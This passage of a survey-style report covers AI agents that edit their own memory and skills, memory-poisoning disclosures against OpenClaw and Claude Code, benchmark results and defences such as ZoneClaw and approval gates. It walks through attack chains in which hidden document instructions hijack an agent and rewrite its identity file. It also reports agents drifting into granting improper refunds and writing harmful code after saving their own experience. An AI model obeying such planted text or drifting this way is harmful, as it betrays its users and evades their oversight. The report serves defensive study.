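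*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) found that AGENTS.md files wasted money rather than causing outright harm. These files tell a coding agent about a software project, and many agent programs can write one automatically. The study tested four combinations of agent and model, including Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2, on 300 tasks from popular projects and 138 from smaller projects whose developers already had such a file.

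Model-written files lowered the success rate by 0.5 points on the popular projects and 2 points on the smaller ones, differences that could easily be chance. They also raised costs by 20% and 23%. The agents followed the files' instructions, which led them to explore and test more. Developer-written files did better than model-written ones by a statistically significant margin, but their advantage over no file could also be chance. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend leaving out model-written files for now and limiting human-written ones to requirements that the agent can't find elsewhere.

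### Drift: when ordinary work changes behaviour

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested whether useful experience could make an agent less safe. A coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through three rounds of ordinary software repairs and saved the strategies it learned. The researchers then asked it to write harmful code, with and without those strategies in its prompt.

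With an empty memory, the agent refused 99.4% of the harmful requests. With its own advice on completing coding tasks in memory, it refused 54.4%, and the share of successful harmful responses rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases, it neither refused nor produced working harmful code. Nobody had put anything malicious into its memory. Perhaps a prompt full of such advice makes the model treat every request as another task to complete. If so, similar advice from a person might have the same effect. The comparison with an empty memory can't rule this out.

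The change can also be sudden. In a simulated customer-service job, Shao and colleagues tested an agent on ten requests after every ten rounds of work. It behaved acceptably until about round 60, then started giving refunds it should have refused. According to the logs, shortly before then it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn good ratings.

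Other models could make the same kind of mistake. The researchers wrote 40 sets of past experiences in which a shortcut had earned good feedback, then gave them to seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models often took the shortcut even when it hurt the user or the business, and never did so without the memories. Because the researchers wrote the memories, the test shows how models use misleading experience but not how often agents would record it.

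Agents can also carry risks forward in the code they write. In 25 further tests, an agent could build a tool for a harmless task, such as unpacking an archive, and then reuse it where security mattered. Eight models acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average, because the tool had a flaw or the agent skipped a necessary check. It's unclear how much reuse contributed, since the agents might have made similar mistakes with new code.

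A short reminder in the prompt reduced the harm from memory. Instructing the coding agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original level.

Restoring an old identity file may not restore the old behaviour. *Layered Mutability* (2026) describes a small experiment with GPT-4.1 mini. The agent began with a self-description that stressed caution, then built up memories under a second one that stressed speed and confidence. After the original description was restored, the agent still behaved much as it had under the second. An OpenClaw user who reverts an unwanted change to SOUL.md should therefore check the memory files too.

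Some changes in an agent's personality come from the current conversation rather than stored text. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models and found that many drifted from their usual manner during long coding sessions. Compressing the conversation didn't reliably reset them. Starting a new session can give a user some idea of the cause. If the odd behaviour disappears, the old conversation was probably responsible, and if it continues, the saved files are a more likely cause.

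### When self-editing helps

Some of the studies that found degradation also found large benefits. On AppWorld, Zhang, Hu and colleagues raised DeepSeek-V3.1's average score from 42.4% to 59.4% with ACE. The model reached 57.2% even without the correct answers, because it received feedback on whether its code had run successfully.

Small edits and reliable feedback both seem to contribute to this success. When ACE had to learn from a stream of financial labelling tasks without being given the correct answers, accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3%. The agent still beat its baseline when the researchers added harmful advice at every fifth step, and fell below it only when they did so at every step.

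ACE did less well in independent tests. Zhang, Lin and colleagues also ran it on AppWorld without correct answers. It raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 68% to 74%, but left GPT-5.4 Mini at 52% and Qwen3.5-27B about where it started. On household tasks it raised GPT-5.4 Mini from 52% to 75%, but keeping the original records raised it to 91%. ACE can be better than no memory, but making small edits doesn't prevent the loss in performance from turning experience into lessons.

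Skills can also improve a great deal. *Skill^∞* used automatic optimisation to reach a pass rate of 60.7% on its version of SkillsBench, compared with 56.4% for skills written by people. So models can write good skills under some conditions, even though their first drafts do poorly.

One such condition is testing each new version. *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills* (2026) had models revise skills over several rounds and used separate validation tasks to choose which version to keep. In 11 of 14 combinations of model and benchmark, the version kept was a revised one, and nine of those 11 also did better on the final test. The paper describes the process as "validation-filtered search rather than steady improvement," meaning that many revisions don't help and validation is used to pick out the few that do.

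Many research systems accept a revised skill without testing it against the old version. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) compared five methods for improving skills and found that only some run tasks with both versions before accepting a change. Others check that the document has the right structure and save it. Hermes Agent's background review is closer to these. It can learn from errors and corrections in the conversation, but it can't run the procedure it is about to save.

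On SkillsBench, *Self-Evolving Skills via Surrogate-Guided Solve-and-Reproduce* (2026) found that models were better at refining existing skills than at writing new ones, which were worse than human-written skills. This supports Hermes Agent's policy of updating a skill that the agent has just used.

Another promising approach is to protect text that has repeatedly proved useful. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) found that unrestricted memory updates made agents worse at old tasks. When the system protected such entries, GPT-5 nano kept nearly all its earlier performance. Pinning a skill in Hermes Agent doesn't protect its wording this way.

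### How far the experiments explain the frameworks' changes

Bloat is the only form of degradation that the frameworks' developers have clearly given as a reason for a policy. It led Nous Research to build its Curator and Letta to build its tools for tidying memory.

Other changes are consistent with the experimental results, but there is no sign that the experiments prompted them. For example, Nous Research made the Curator's merging of skills optional in June 2026, a month after Zhang, Lin and colleagues published their results on rewriting, but it gave other reasons for the change.

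Letta hasn't explained why it brought back memory limits later in 2026. The research may also have prompted that change, since the same researchers had tested Letta. But the limits wouldn't solve the problem the researchers described, because in the science simulation memory became less useful at every size they tried.

Developers sometimes name the research behind a rule, as OpenClaw's developers do in their advice on recording preferences. Showing that an experiment influenced the other changes would require a similar statement from a maintainer.

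In the puzzle tests, the model could also update its memory hundreds of times, often after every problem. Hermes Agent's background review runs less often, and much of what it saves is simple facts, such as a port number, which are easier to keep intact than a problem-solving strategy. The results therefore show how self-editing can go wrong, but not how often this happens to ordinary users.

Letta's git histories would allow a more direct test. A developer could restore an agent's memory from several points over six months, run the same tasks with each version and with no memory, and see whether the later versions led to better results.

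## Memory poisoning: security disclosures and the responses to them

In memory poisoning, an attacker plants text in the files or records that an agent loads in later sessions. The attacker usually puts the text somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page, an email or a downloaded skill. If the agent saves it, the text appears in later prompts alongside the user's own instructions.

Ordinary prompt injection also relies on text that the agent reads during a task, but its effect normally ends with the session. After that the text is no longer in the prompt, and the attacker has to get the agent to read it again. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary prompt injection to reflected cross-site scripting, in which a malicious script runs only when somebody opens a particular link. It compares memory poisoning to stored cross-site scripting, in which the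 website saves the script and sends it to later visitors.

A line planted in an agent's memory can cause harm long afterward. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis*, from late January 2026, warns that persistent memory allows "stateful, delayed-execution attacks." By the time the agent acts on the line, the user may not know which email or web page it came from.

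Poisoning can also be harder to notice than degradation. Users who compare results over time have a fair chance of spotting degraded memory, because the agent gets worse at its job. A poisoned agent may do its job perfectly while also taking an action nobody requested, such as sending a copy of a message to a stranger. *ZoneClaw* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks of this kind on OpenClaw running Claude Sonnet 4.6. In every successful attack, the agent also completed the user's task.

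### How a saved claim becomes a standing instruction

OpenClaw loads the user's preferences, the agent's summaries and claims from outside sources together, without labels to show how far the model should trust each one. Ma and colleagues tested the effect of this with a harmless example. They added a writing convention to the agent's memory that called for a short review of risks and assumptions in its documents, then gave the agent 30 office tasks that didn't ask for such a review.

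| What the agent had been told | Tasks in which it added the review |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the convention | 0 of 30 |
| The convention, in memory | 14 of 30 |
| The convention in memory, and a user instruction overriding it | 0 of 30 |
| The convention in memory, and a remembered rule against unrequested additions | 4 of 30 |

The agent followed the convention in nearly half the tasks only because it was in memory. A direct instruction from the user stopped this, but users can only override a line in memory if they know about it. The general rule against additions helped but did not fully solve the problem.

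A malicious email can fool an agent that has no write access to its own files, but the agent can't save the email's instructions for later tasks. An agent with write access could add those instructions to SOUL.md, where they would reach every later task.

### OpenClaw: from a shared document to the identity file

OpenClaw's documentation for version 2026.1.13, which predates the main disclosures, warned that "prompt injection is not solved" and advised owners to restrict who could message the agent. Soon afterwards, the security company Zenity demonstrated how much an attacker could do with one injection. Zenity Labs' *OpenClaw or OpenDoor?* is undated, but Underhill (2026) reported on it on 4 February in *OpenClaw or Open Door?*.

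In Zenity's scenario, an employee runs OpenClaw on a work computer and connects it to the company's chat system and shared documents. The employee gives the agent a routine task involving a document that looks like normal business text but contains hidden instructions. The agent follows them and changes its settings so that it also accepts commands from the attacker's chat account.

From that account, Zenity's researchers could have the agent copy and delete files. They also had it rewrite SOUL.md, which OpenClaw lets the agent edit by default, so that it would keep seeking instructions from them. A scheduled job on the computer restored the altered text at regular intervals. An owner who removed the strange chat account would therefore still have a compromised agent, and the job would soon undo any manual correction to SOUL.md.

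The attackers got in through a document and a settings change, then used the identity file to keep their access. Zenity stressed that "no software vulnerability is required," because each step used an intended feature of OpenClaw. In their tests, the researchers saw no guardrails for detecting injected instructions, and concluded that OpenClaw relied mainly on the model to tell the owner's instructions from a stranger's.

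HiddenLayer, another security company, demonstrated a similar attack that started from a web page. MITRE (2026), a non-profit organisation that catalogues attacks on AI systems, dates the case to 3 February. The agent ran the attacker's script, which added lasting instructions to the agent's future system prompts. HiddenLayer's *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw* lists backdoors in local memory, stolen passwords and hijacked accounts among the dangers.

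Zenity's account includes no reply from OpenClaw's maintainers. According to GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026), OpenClaw version 2026.4.23 lets an agent use its settings tool to change only a short approved list of settings, because the model is "not a trusted principal." The list doesn't protect SOUL.md or the memory files, which are prose rather than settings.

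### Malicious skills on ClawHub

A user who installs a malicious skill installs the attacker's text directly, so the attacker doesn't need to persuade the agent to save anything. An OpenClaw skill also runs with the agent's full permissions, so it can change memory files. Uninstalling the skill removes its own text but not a line it has already added to MEMORY.md.

Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* (2026) gives a timeline for one such skill on OpenClaw's registry, ClawHub. On 2 February, a researcher at Snyk, which makes software security tools, identified the malicious skill, which had 7,743 downloads. It disappeared from the registry the next day, but later that day another Snyk researcher found that the attacker had returned with a renamed version, which was still active.

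On 5 February, Snyk (2026) published a broader audit called ToxicSkills, covering 3,984 skills from ClawHub and another directory, skills.sh.

| What Snyk counted | Skills | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any security flaw, including careless handling of passwords | 1,467 | 36.8% |
| At least one critical issue | 534 | 13.4% |
| Malicious, as confirmed by human reviewers | 76 | 1.9% |
| Confirmed malicious and still on ClawHub | 8 | 0.2% |

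Snyk's headline is misleading. It cites 1,467 "malicious payloads" and prompt injection in 36% of skills, but Snyk's prompt injection detector flagged only 2.6% of the skills on ClawHub, and most of the 1,467 may be merely careless or exposed to risk. For example, Snyk counts fetching web content as a flaw, though that is often a skill's whole purpose. However, the estimate of 76 malicious skills is probably too low, since people reviewed only some of the skills.

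Other counts are higher. *341 Malicious Skills Found on ClawHub* (Intelligibberish, 2026) reports that Koi Security audited 2,857 skills and found 341 malicious ones, or about 12%. One attacker had published 335 of them, so the figure mostly reflects how easily one person could flood the registry. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) later cited a total of more than 1,184 malicious skills.

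These totals don't show how many skills poisoned an agent's memory. Most of the malicious skills that Snyk describes were designed to steal passwords or money, or to take control of the computer. Snyk advises users to check SOUL.md and MEMORY.md for unauthorised changes, but none of its eight detection categories is specific to memory. *ClawdPwned*, a study that identified 49 likely malicious OpenClaw skills, describes one that put attacker-controlled content into the agent's memory.

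At the time of the audit, anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish a skill on ClawHub, and Snyk found no security review or code signing. According to Intelligibberish, the registry had responded by 5 February with a button for reporting suspicious skills. ClawHub now publishes security reviews of individual skills.

### Claude Code: a package that rewrote memory

Cisco found a way to poison the memory of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code keeps notes about each project in a file called MEMORY.md, and the version Cisco tested put the file's first 200 lines directly into the system prompt. Cisco's post is undated, but the flaw was public and fixed by 14 April 2026, when Help Net Security interviewed Idan Habler, one of the researchers, in *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026).

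The attack began with a user's ordinary request to set up a software project that came from an untrusted source. Claude Code offered to install the packages the project needed, and the user agreed. One package ran a script during installation that overwrote the memory files of all the user's projects. The script also changed settings so that the attacker's text would reach the model with every prompt, even after a reboot.

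The researchers first planted a harmless instruction to begin each answer with a set phrase, and Claude Code followed it every time. They then planted text that presented unsafe habits as project requirements, and asked where to keep an API key, which works like a password for an online service. The agent recommended a source file that anyone with access to the code could read, and gave no warning.

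In this case a script, rather than the agent, wrote the poisoned text using the user's own permissions, so a rule against the agent editing its memory would not have prevented it.

Anthropic responded in version 2.1.50 by removing user memories from the system prompt, so the files no longer had the same authority as the core instructions there. But Anthropic declined to treat every change to these files as a security failure. According to Cisco, Anthropic fully trusts the user of the machine and any scripts that run as that user. Anthropic also holds users responsible for checking the packages they install.

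### How often does outside text reach memory?

*When Malicious Instructions Persist* (Huang, Zhang and Jia, 2026) measured how often an attacker could poison an agent's memory just by publishing a document. The study tested OpenClaw and Claude Code, each with three models: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3-Max. In each test, a user first asked the agent a question about a text, PDF or image that contained a malicious rule. The user then started a new session and asked for an ordinary task, such as adding an event to a calendar. The rule was meant to make the agent leak private information during the task, for example by inviting a stranger to the event.

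| Measure | What it counts | OpenClaw | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection success | First-part trials that left the rule in the agent's memory | 73.7% | 66.9% |
| Cross-session success | New-session trials in which the stored rule caused a leak | 55.5% | 81.7% |

For Claude Code, the second percentage is higher than the first. That would be impossible if both covered the same trials, so the new sessions presumably started with the rule already in memory. If so, the whole attack would work about 41% of the time on OpenClaw and 55% on Claude Code. These estimates are rough because the rule may be easier to plant in some situations than in others.

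The user would have had little reason to be suspicious, because with every model the agent still answered the original question correctly more than 80% of the time. After five unrelated tasks, most of the stored rules still worked nearly as well as before, though some had become much less effective.

Huang and colleagues then tested a simple defence on the calendar task only. Before and after the user's request, they added a reminder telling the agent not to save rules from outside sources without the user's confirmation. For PDFs and images, injection success fell from 50–83% to less than 7%. For plain text, it fell only from 100% to 67% on OpenClaw and from 97% to 84% on Claude Code. The researchers suggest that agents more readily recognise a PDF or image as outside material because they have to open it with a tool.

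Once the rule was in memory, a similar reminder had almost no effect, even though it told the agent to get confirmation before disclosing information on the basis of a stored rule. The attack's cross-session success rate stayed at 96.7% on Claude Code and fell from 97.8% to 96.7% on OpenClaw. The model may by then have regarded the rule as the user's own wish, so a warning about outsiders wouldn't seem to apply.

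The paper came out several months after Anthropic moved memories out of Claude Code's system prompt, so that change probably doesn't stop a model from following poisoned memories. However, the study didn't test Anthropic's models.

Gadgil and colleagues, by contrast, couldn't reliably use outside content to make an agent overwrite its own trusted files in early trials with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The Anthropic and OpenAI models they used may resist such attacks better, but that can't be the whole explanation, because when Ma and colleagues ran OpenClaw with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the attacker's claims reached memory in every trial in six of their eight test conditions. The type of file probably matters too. Agents routinely add to their memory, whereas an outside request to change their main instructions looks more unusual.

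### What agents do with poisoned files

For their main experiment, Gadgil and colleagues planted malicious instructions directly in the files of a fictional software engineer, without addressing how an attacker would get them there, and gave agents ordinary tasks. The three instructions were meant to make the agent expose a private key, install an outdated package with known security flaws, or recommend a particular credit card. Each percentage is the share of ten trials in which the agent did what the attacker wanted.

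| Agent and model | Expose a key | Install an unsafe package | Recommend the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% |

Each instruction was in a different file, so the columns don't show which goal is easiest. With only ten trials, small differences between models mean little. Still, the two stronger models never exposed the key but usually installed the package. An instruction to use a certain version of a package looks like a normal project requirement, so a model has to know about the flaw to object.

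GPT-5.2's score of zero for the package is misleading because the model accepted the instruction as legitimate, though it didn't carry it out. In one example, it copied the instruction into AGENTS.md, the most trusted file in the workspace, and told the user to do the installation. An agent that reorganizes its own files can therefore give a planted instruction more authority than the attacker did.

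The researchers also checked whether the planted text was still there after three sessions. Opus 4.7 resisted the key and card attacks completely, yet it left the key instruction in place in all ten runs and the card instruction in nine. It told the user that the card instruction looked like an attack and asked whether to delete it. Asking avoids deleting something the user wanted, but if the user doesn't answer, a weaker model may open the same file in the next session and follow the instruction.

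Both GPT models often deleted the instruction to expose the key and wrote a security rule in its place. Making files read-only helps keep malicious text out, but it also stops the agent from removing any that is already there.

In one attack, Haiku 4.5 exposed the key in 60% of first sessions and 100% of later ones. Gadgil and colleagues think the rate rose because the first session left the harmful code in the project, and the model then treated it as an established convention.

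### Hardened versions of OpenClaw

Niu and colleagues built SafeClawArena, a benchmark of 406 attacks on OpenClaw and two related agent runtimes, NemoClaw and SeClaw. SeClaw adds defences such as a sandbox and checks on skills and memory. The researchers ran each runtime with five models and planted fake passwords so that a program could detect leaks.

Sixty of the attacks target text or settings that persist between sessions. For these, the evaluation program restarts the runtime, then checks whether the planted material survived and whether it influences a new conversation. The success rates seem to include cases in which the material survived but had no influence, because the benchmark's separate severity scores are too low for it to have done both in every successful attack.

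| Model | OpenClaw | SeClaw |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 78.3% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.7% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60.0% | 61.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.0% | 31.7% |

On OpenClaw, the choice of model changed the attack success rate almost eightfold. SeClaw's defences helped both GPT models a great deal but didn't help the others. With SeClaw, five more of the 60 attacks succeeded against Gemini 3.1 Pro, which could easily be chance. Successful attacks against Claude Opus 4.6 rose from six to 19, which is harder to dismiss. Niu and colleagues conclude that developers should test a defence with the model that will use it, because closing one route can shift a leak to another.

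Some attacks, such as malicious plugins, never involve the model's judgement, because plugins are code that runs inside the runtime. Malicious plugins bundled with skills succeeded every time on OpenClaw and NemoClaw but always failed on SeClaw, because SeClaw doesn't load such plugins.

These tests used OpenClaw version 2026.3.12, so they don't reflect later fixes. None of the four studies tested Letta or Hermes Agent. Both can read outside content and save memories without being asked, so they could have the same weakness, but these percentages don't apply to them.

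### Are an agent's own files trustworthy?

OpenClaw's *docs(security): clarify workspace memory trust boundary*, an undated change to the project's security policy, describes MEMORY.md and the daily notes as "trusted local operator state." The maintainers argue that anyone who can edit those files has already got past the boundary that protects the owner. They therefore won't treat it as a vulnerability if an attacker writes something malicious into a memory file and the agent's search tool later returns it. They advise people who don't trust each other to use separate accounts or computers.

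This is a reasonable way to sort bug reports, because someone who can write to the owner's files can usually do much worse than edit the agent's notes. In Cisco's attack on Claude Code, for example, the malicious script ran with the user's permissions and could change other settings, so protecting MEMORY.md would have contained only part of the damage.

The argument is much weaker for an attack that starts with an email. In the tests by Huang and colleagues and by Ma and colleagues, the attacker couldn't write to any of the owner's files, but the agent read the attacker's text on the owner's behalf and saved it there. The owner still controlled the machine but hadn't necessarily written or approved every line on it.

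OpenClaw's undated policy also puts prompt injection attacks out of scope. Another version excludes attacks that rely on prompt injection alone and don't bypass a policy, login or sandbox. Someone who reports that an email got into MEMORY.md could therefore have the report rejected on two grounds, because the email is prompt injection and the memory file is trusted. The maintainers' documentation warns owners that prompt injection is dangerous, but the exclusions leave the owner and the model to deal with it.

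OpenClaw's rules also treat memory files as trusted, even though the model that can write them isn't trusted to change sensitive settings. Settings control what the runtime permits, while memory only influences the model, so one could defend the difference. But that influence may be enough for an attacker if the agent can already run commands.

Habler, a Cisco researcher, replied to this general view in *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, published by OWASP, a non-profit that issues security guidance. Habler, who also co-leads OWASP's work on memory poisoning, calls Anthropic's change the right fix for the path Cisco found, but argues that memory "should be treated as part of the attack surface" and wants companies to govern it as carefully as passwords and user identities. Gadgil and colleagues recommend explicit review of any change to high-impact files such as AGENTS.md.

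The maintainers and researchers disagree less than it first appears. No memory policy can protect a machine on which an attacker is already running code, as the maintainers say, but the researchers are also right that an agent can take in hostile text without such a break-in. A record of where each piece of text came from, and a rule limiting what outside text can do, would help when there has been no break-in.

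### Separating what an agent remembers from what it obeys

ZoneClaw, the system that Ma and colleagues built, follows this approach. It divides OpenClaw's memory into three zones:

- The policy zone holds fixed rules written by the user.
- The trusted zone holds facts that the user has accepted or that the system has checked against approved sources.
- The untrusted zone holds claims from outside, along with their source.

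Suppose an attacker sends an email claiming that the agent should now send a copy of every invoice to a new address. A process called the observer reads the email and records the claim in the untrusted zone, but it can't send anything. The processes that plan and carry out the user's tasks can't read that zone, so the next invoice goes only to the usual recipient. A gatekeeper can move the claim into the trusted zone, but only after checking it against the other two zones, which the attacker can't edit directly.

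The agent can therefore remember the email without obeying it. OpenClaw's own provenance check has a similar aim, but it doesn't cover the agent's direct edits.

Attacks succeeded in 372 of 480 trials on ordinary OpenClaw and in six of 480 with ZoneClaw. The trials covered four kinds of attack, four models and two ways of starting the task. An attack counted as successful only if it achieved the attacker's goal in a later session. With ZoneClaw, the agent completed the user's task in 458 of the 480 trials.

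Ma and colleagues also adapted four existing defences for comparison. Adding up their results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 gives these totals:

| Defence | How it works | Successful attacks, of 120 | User tasks completed, of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 97 | 71 |
| MELON | Runs the task again with the user's request hidden | 97 | 67 |
| Watcher | Monitors what the agent writes to memory | 82 | 67 |
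| ClawGuard | Checks actions before the agent takes them | 72 | 66 |
| PrivSep | Separates the agent's privileges | 60 | 67 |
| ZoneClaw | Limits which memories can guide actions | 0 | 114 |

Half of these attacks make the agent use the wrong source of information, so a successful attack also spoils the user's task. That explains why agents without a defence completed so few tasks. Each of the other defences had at least one strength. ClawGuard, for example, completely stopped an attack that copied emails to a stranger but hardly affected a similar one in a chat app. A competitor adapted these defences, and their original developers might have done so more effectively.

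The gatekeeper promoted harmless facts in all 30 trials and malicious instructions in none of 30. Without the cross-check, most malicious claims got into the trusted zone, although few led to a successful attack. Two attacks designed by people who knew how ZoneClaw works also failed in all 30 trials.

ZoneClaw is still a prototype. It gives each process its own prompt and set of tools, but the operating system doesn't enforce the boundaries, so a malicious script like the one in Cisco's test could presumably write straight to the trusted zone. The design may also slow down legitimate changes. If a supplier really has a new address and nothing in trusted memory confirms it, the gatekeeper should leave the claim where it is until the user accepts it.

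## Approval gates and scanners, and why they are often off by default

In ZoneClaw, software determines whether a remembered claim may guide the agent. A runtime can instead leave that decision to the user through an approval gate, which holds an agent's proposed edit until a person accepts or rejects it.

Suppose a user asks for one letter in French, and the agent wrongly concludes that the user always wants French. It tries to save "User prefers French" to its memory. A gate is one of several controls that could apply to this edit:

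| Control | What happens to the entry |
|---|---|
| Approval gate | It waits until the user accepts or rejects it |
| Read-only guard, such as Letta's `read_only` field | The runtime refuses it if the text is locked, and asks nobody |
| Scanner, which looks for dangerous patterns | It goes through, because nothing in it looks dangerous |
| Log, such as Letta's git history | It goes through, and the runtime keeps a record |

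When an agent saves a false belief about the user, only the approval gate gives the user a chance to catch it before it takes effect. A scanner is little use because the false belief looks like any other sentence.

### Hermes Agent's `write_approval` setting

Hermes Agent has separate approval gates for memory and skills, each with its own `write_approval` setting that is off by default. According to the release notes for version 0.17.0, copied in *chore(deps): update dependency nousresearch/hermes-agent to v2026.6.19*, this on/off setting replaced a three-way one called `write_mode`. The removed option was probably a ban on all writes, because according to a comment in the code, the gate intentionally has no such state. Users who want no saved memory can turn memory off.

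What happens to an edit depends on where it comes from:

| Edit | Gate off (default) | Gate on |
|---|---|---|
| Memory, during the user's turn in a terminal | Saved immediately | The user sees the full entry and answers on the spot |
| Memory, during the user's turn on a messaging app | Saved immediately | Waits in a queue |
| New memory entry from the background review | Saved immediately | Waits in a queue |
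| Background review changes or removes a memory entry | Waits in a queue | Waits in a queue |
| Any skill edit, from the user's turn or the background | Saved immediately | Waits in a queue |

*Write-approval gate + pending store for memory and skill writes*, the gate's source file in a July 2026 mirror of the code, attributes the "wrong assumptions" that users had complained about to the background review. Nous Research also recommends the gate to anyone who finds that "the agent saved a wrong assumption about me." Neither source cites a particular complaint, so it's hard to tell how many users had the problem or how serious it was.

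The background review is a plausible cause of such complaints. A user can correct a misunderstanding while chatting with the agent, but the review starts after the agent has answered and has to infer from the conversation what is worth keeping. By default, the user then gets a short notice in the chat, such as "Memory updated," without the new text. A `verbose` setting adds a preview. Users can also turn the notices off, but the review still saves things.

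Background edits have to wait in a queue because the review runs in a separate thread that can't pause to ask the user. Messaging apps have the same limitation because the terminal's approval prompt doesn't work there.

Skill edits always wait in a queue because of their size. According to the source file, a typical memory entry is about 200 characters, while a skill is 10 to 100 KB, which is "too big to eyeball mid-loop." Even 10 KB is roughly 1,700 words of English. The queue shows a one-line summary of each edit. The user can ask for the full comparison with the old text, though messaging apps cut it short.

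These summaries aren't much help in judging an edit. For a new skill, the user sees its name, size and description, but the agent wrote the description, so a bad skill can easily have a sensible description. For a correction, the summary might be "patch 'deploy-site' SKILL.md (+3/-1 lines)", from which the user can't tell whether the three new lines are right. Someone who approves skills from the summaries alone is trusting the agent almost as much as someone who leaves the gate off.

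### An exception that is on by default

The queue for background changes and removals is easy to miss because Nous Research's main settings table still describes the default as "write freely," and the exception appears several paragraphs later. In the July code, turning the gate off let every edit through, so Nous Research seems to have added the exception after that.

It hasn't explained why. One likely reason is that a new entry is easy to delete, whereas a change or removal can destroy text that the user wanted. Nous Research had already found a similar problem with the memory tool's old `replace` action. Models used it to swap a phrase, but it overwrote the whole entry, including any other facts there. Nous Research has since removed that action.

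The exception can also cause problems for people who don't know about the queue. If the review finds that the user has changed jobs, it can add the new job immediately, but its proposal to remove the old one waits for the user's approval. The agent's prompt could then include both jobs. A full memory might cause more trouble, because the review would need approval to make room for a new entry.

An edit can wait in the queue for days, and the agent may change the same entry in the meantime. Nous Research's runtime therefore stores the full text of the entry that each queued change or removal would affect. If that entry has changed by the time the user approves the edit, the runtime refuses to apply it, because the user might unknowingly overwrite newer text.

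### What the gate doesn't cover

Like the change ledger, the gate probably misses edits that the agent makes with its general file tools or a terminal. SOUL.md also has no `write_approval` setting.

In the July code, the gate also stays off if the runtime can't read the configuration file or doesn't recognise the setting's value. The runtime accepts "approve" and "enabled," for example, but "required" leaves the gate off. A user could check whether the gate is on by asking the agent to remember something harmless and seeing whether an approval prompt appears.

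Hermes Agent handles dangerous terminal commands more strictly. Nous Research's *Running Hermes on a Personal or Work Machine* explains that the runtime denies a command if nobody answers the approval request within 300 seconds. Parts of the memory gate are similarly strict. For example, if the runtime can't write a held edit to the queue, it loses the edit rather than saving it without approval.

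Version 0.17.0 added a way for an administrator to lock settings by storing them in a folder that ordinary users can't change. A company could presumably use this to stop an agent from turning `write_approval` off, as long as the agent doesn't run with administrator rights.

### The scanner for skills the agent writes

Hermes Agent has a setting, `guard_agent_created`, that works independently of `write_approval` and scans the agent's skill edits for signs of stolen passwords, prompt injection, or instructions to send private data elsewhere. If the scanner finds any, the runtime shows the user the reason and requests approval before saving the edit.

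This setting is also off by default. Nous Research explains that legitimate skills often mention the folder that holds SSH keys or the name of an API key, and they were "tripping the heuristic too often." For example, a skill for deploying a website may need to specify which key to use, and a scanner that only matches patterns can flag this as an attempt to steal the key.

Other scanners have the same problem. In a comparison of eight scanners on the security site ramimac.me, an AI agent investigated the five skills that each scanner had ranked as most dangerous. It found no malicious skills among the 40 findings, though some of its verdicts may be wrong. In 31 cases the scanner had correctly spotted a pattern, but the skill had a legitimate reason for it. The other nine were scanner errors. The comparison used only pattern matching, although some of the scanners can also have a model judge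 what the text means. A user who had to answer 40 such warnings would probably stop reading them carefully.

Hermes Agent is stricter with text from elsewhere. According to Nous Research, it scans every skill a user installs from an online registry, and the user can't override a "dangerous" verdict. It also scans skills that come with a software project, even after the user has chosen to trust the project. If one looks dangerous, the runtime hides it from the agent.

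This division is sensible only if the agent's own skills contain nothing but its own ideas. Research on memory poisoning suggests that an agent can read a malicious web page and write the attacker's instructions into a skill. The runtime would scan those instructions if they came from a registry, but by default it doesn't when the agent writes them.

Memory entries do go through a scan by default, perhaps because they are short and reach every later session. False alarms seem possible there too, since one of Nous Research's examples of a good memory entry includes the location of an SSH key, the kind of detail that set off the skill scanner.

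### Approval in Letta and OpenClaw

Letta added human approval in version 0.12 of its server, released around the time of its new memory tool in autumn 2025. According to the release notes, tools "can now require human approval before execution." Developers use the API or Letta's visual editor to choose which tools need approval.

This control is broader than Hermes Agent's because it can apply to any tool, such as one that sends email. But it covers a whole tool rather than particular text, so a developer who required approval for the memory tool would have to approve a note about the user's holiday as well as a change to the persona.

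Letta's move to files has probably made approval gates less useful for memory, because a developer would have to require approval for terminal commands too, and the agent would then stop constantly during ordinary work. A better place for a gate would be the commit, where Letta already checks for locked files. Letta's option for reviewing memory updates before they apply isn't a substitute, because the agent does the reviewing.

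OpenClaw also has approvals, but for changes to SOUL.md it relies on the template's instruction that the agent tell the user. The agent can follow this instruction by reporting a change after making it, so the user may not get to approve the change first.

### The case for leaving gates off

The only reason given in the code for leaving `write_approval` off is that "existing installs keep their current behaviour until the user opts in." That's a good reason not to change the setting during an update, but it doesn't explain why the gate is also off for new users. Nous Research could turn it on for new installations only.

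Nous Research doesn't seem to regard the gate as a basic precaution either. Its guide to running Hermes Agent on a personal or work computer ends with a "cautious starting config." It requires a person to approve every flagged command, blocks some commands outright and runs the rest in a container, but it doesn't include `write_approval`. If users limit the file tools to certain folders, the guide recommends including the folder that holds the agent's memory, skills and SOUL.md.

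A fuller argument for the default has to be pieced together from what Nous Research has written about other features:

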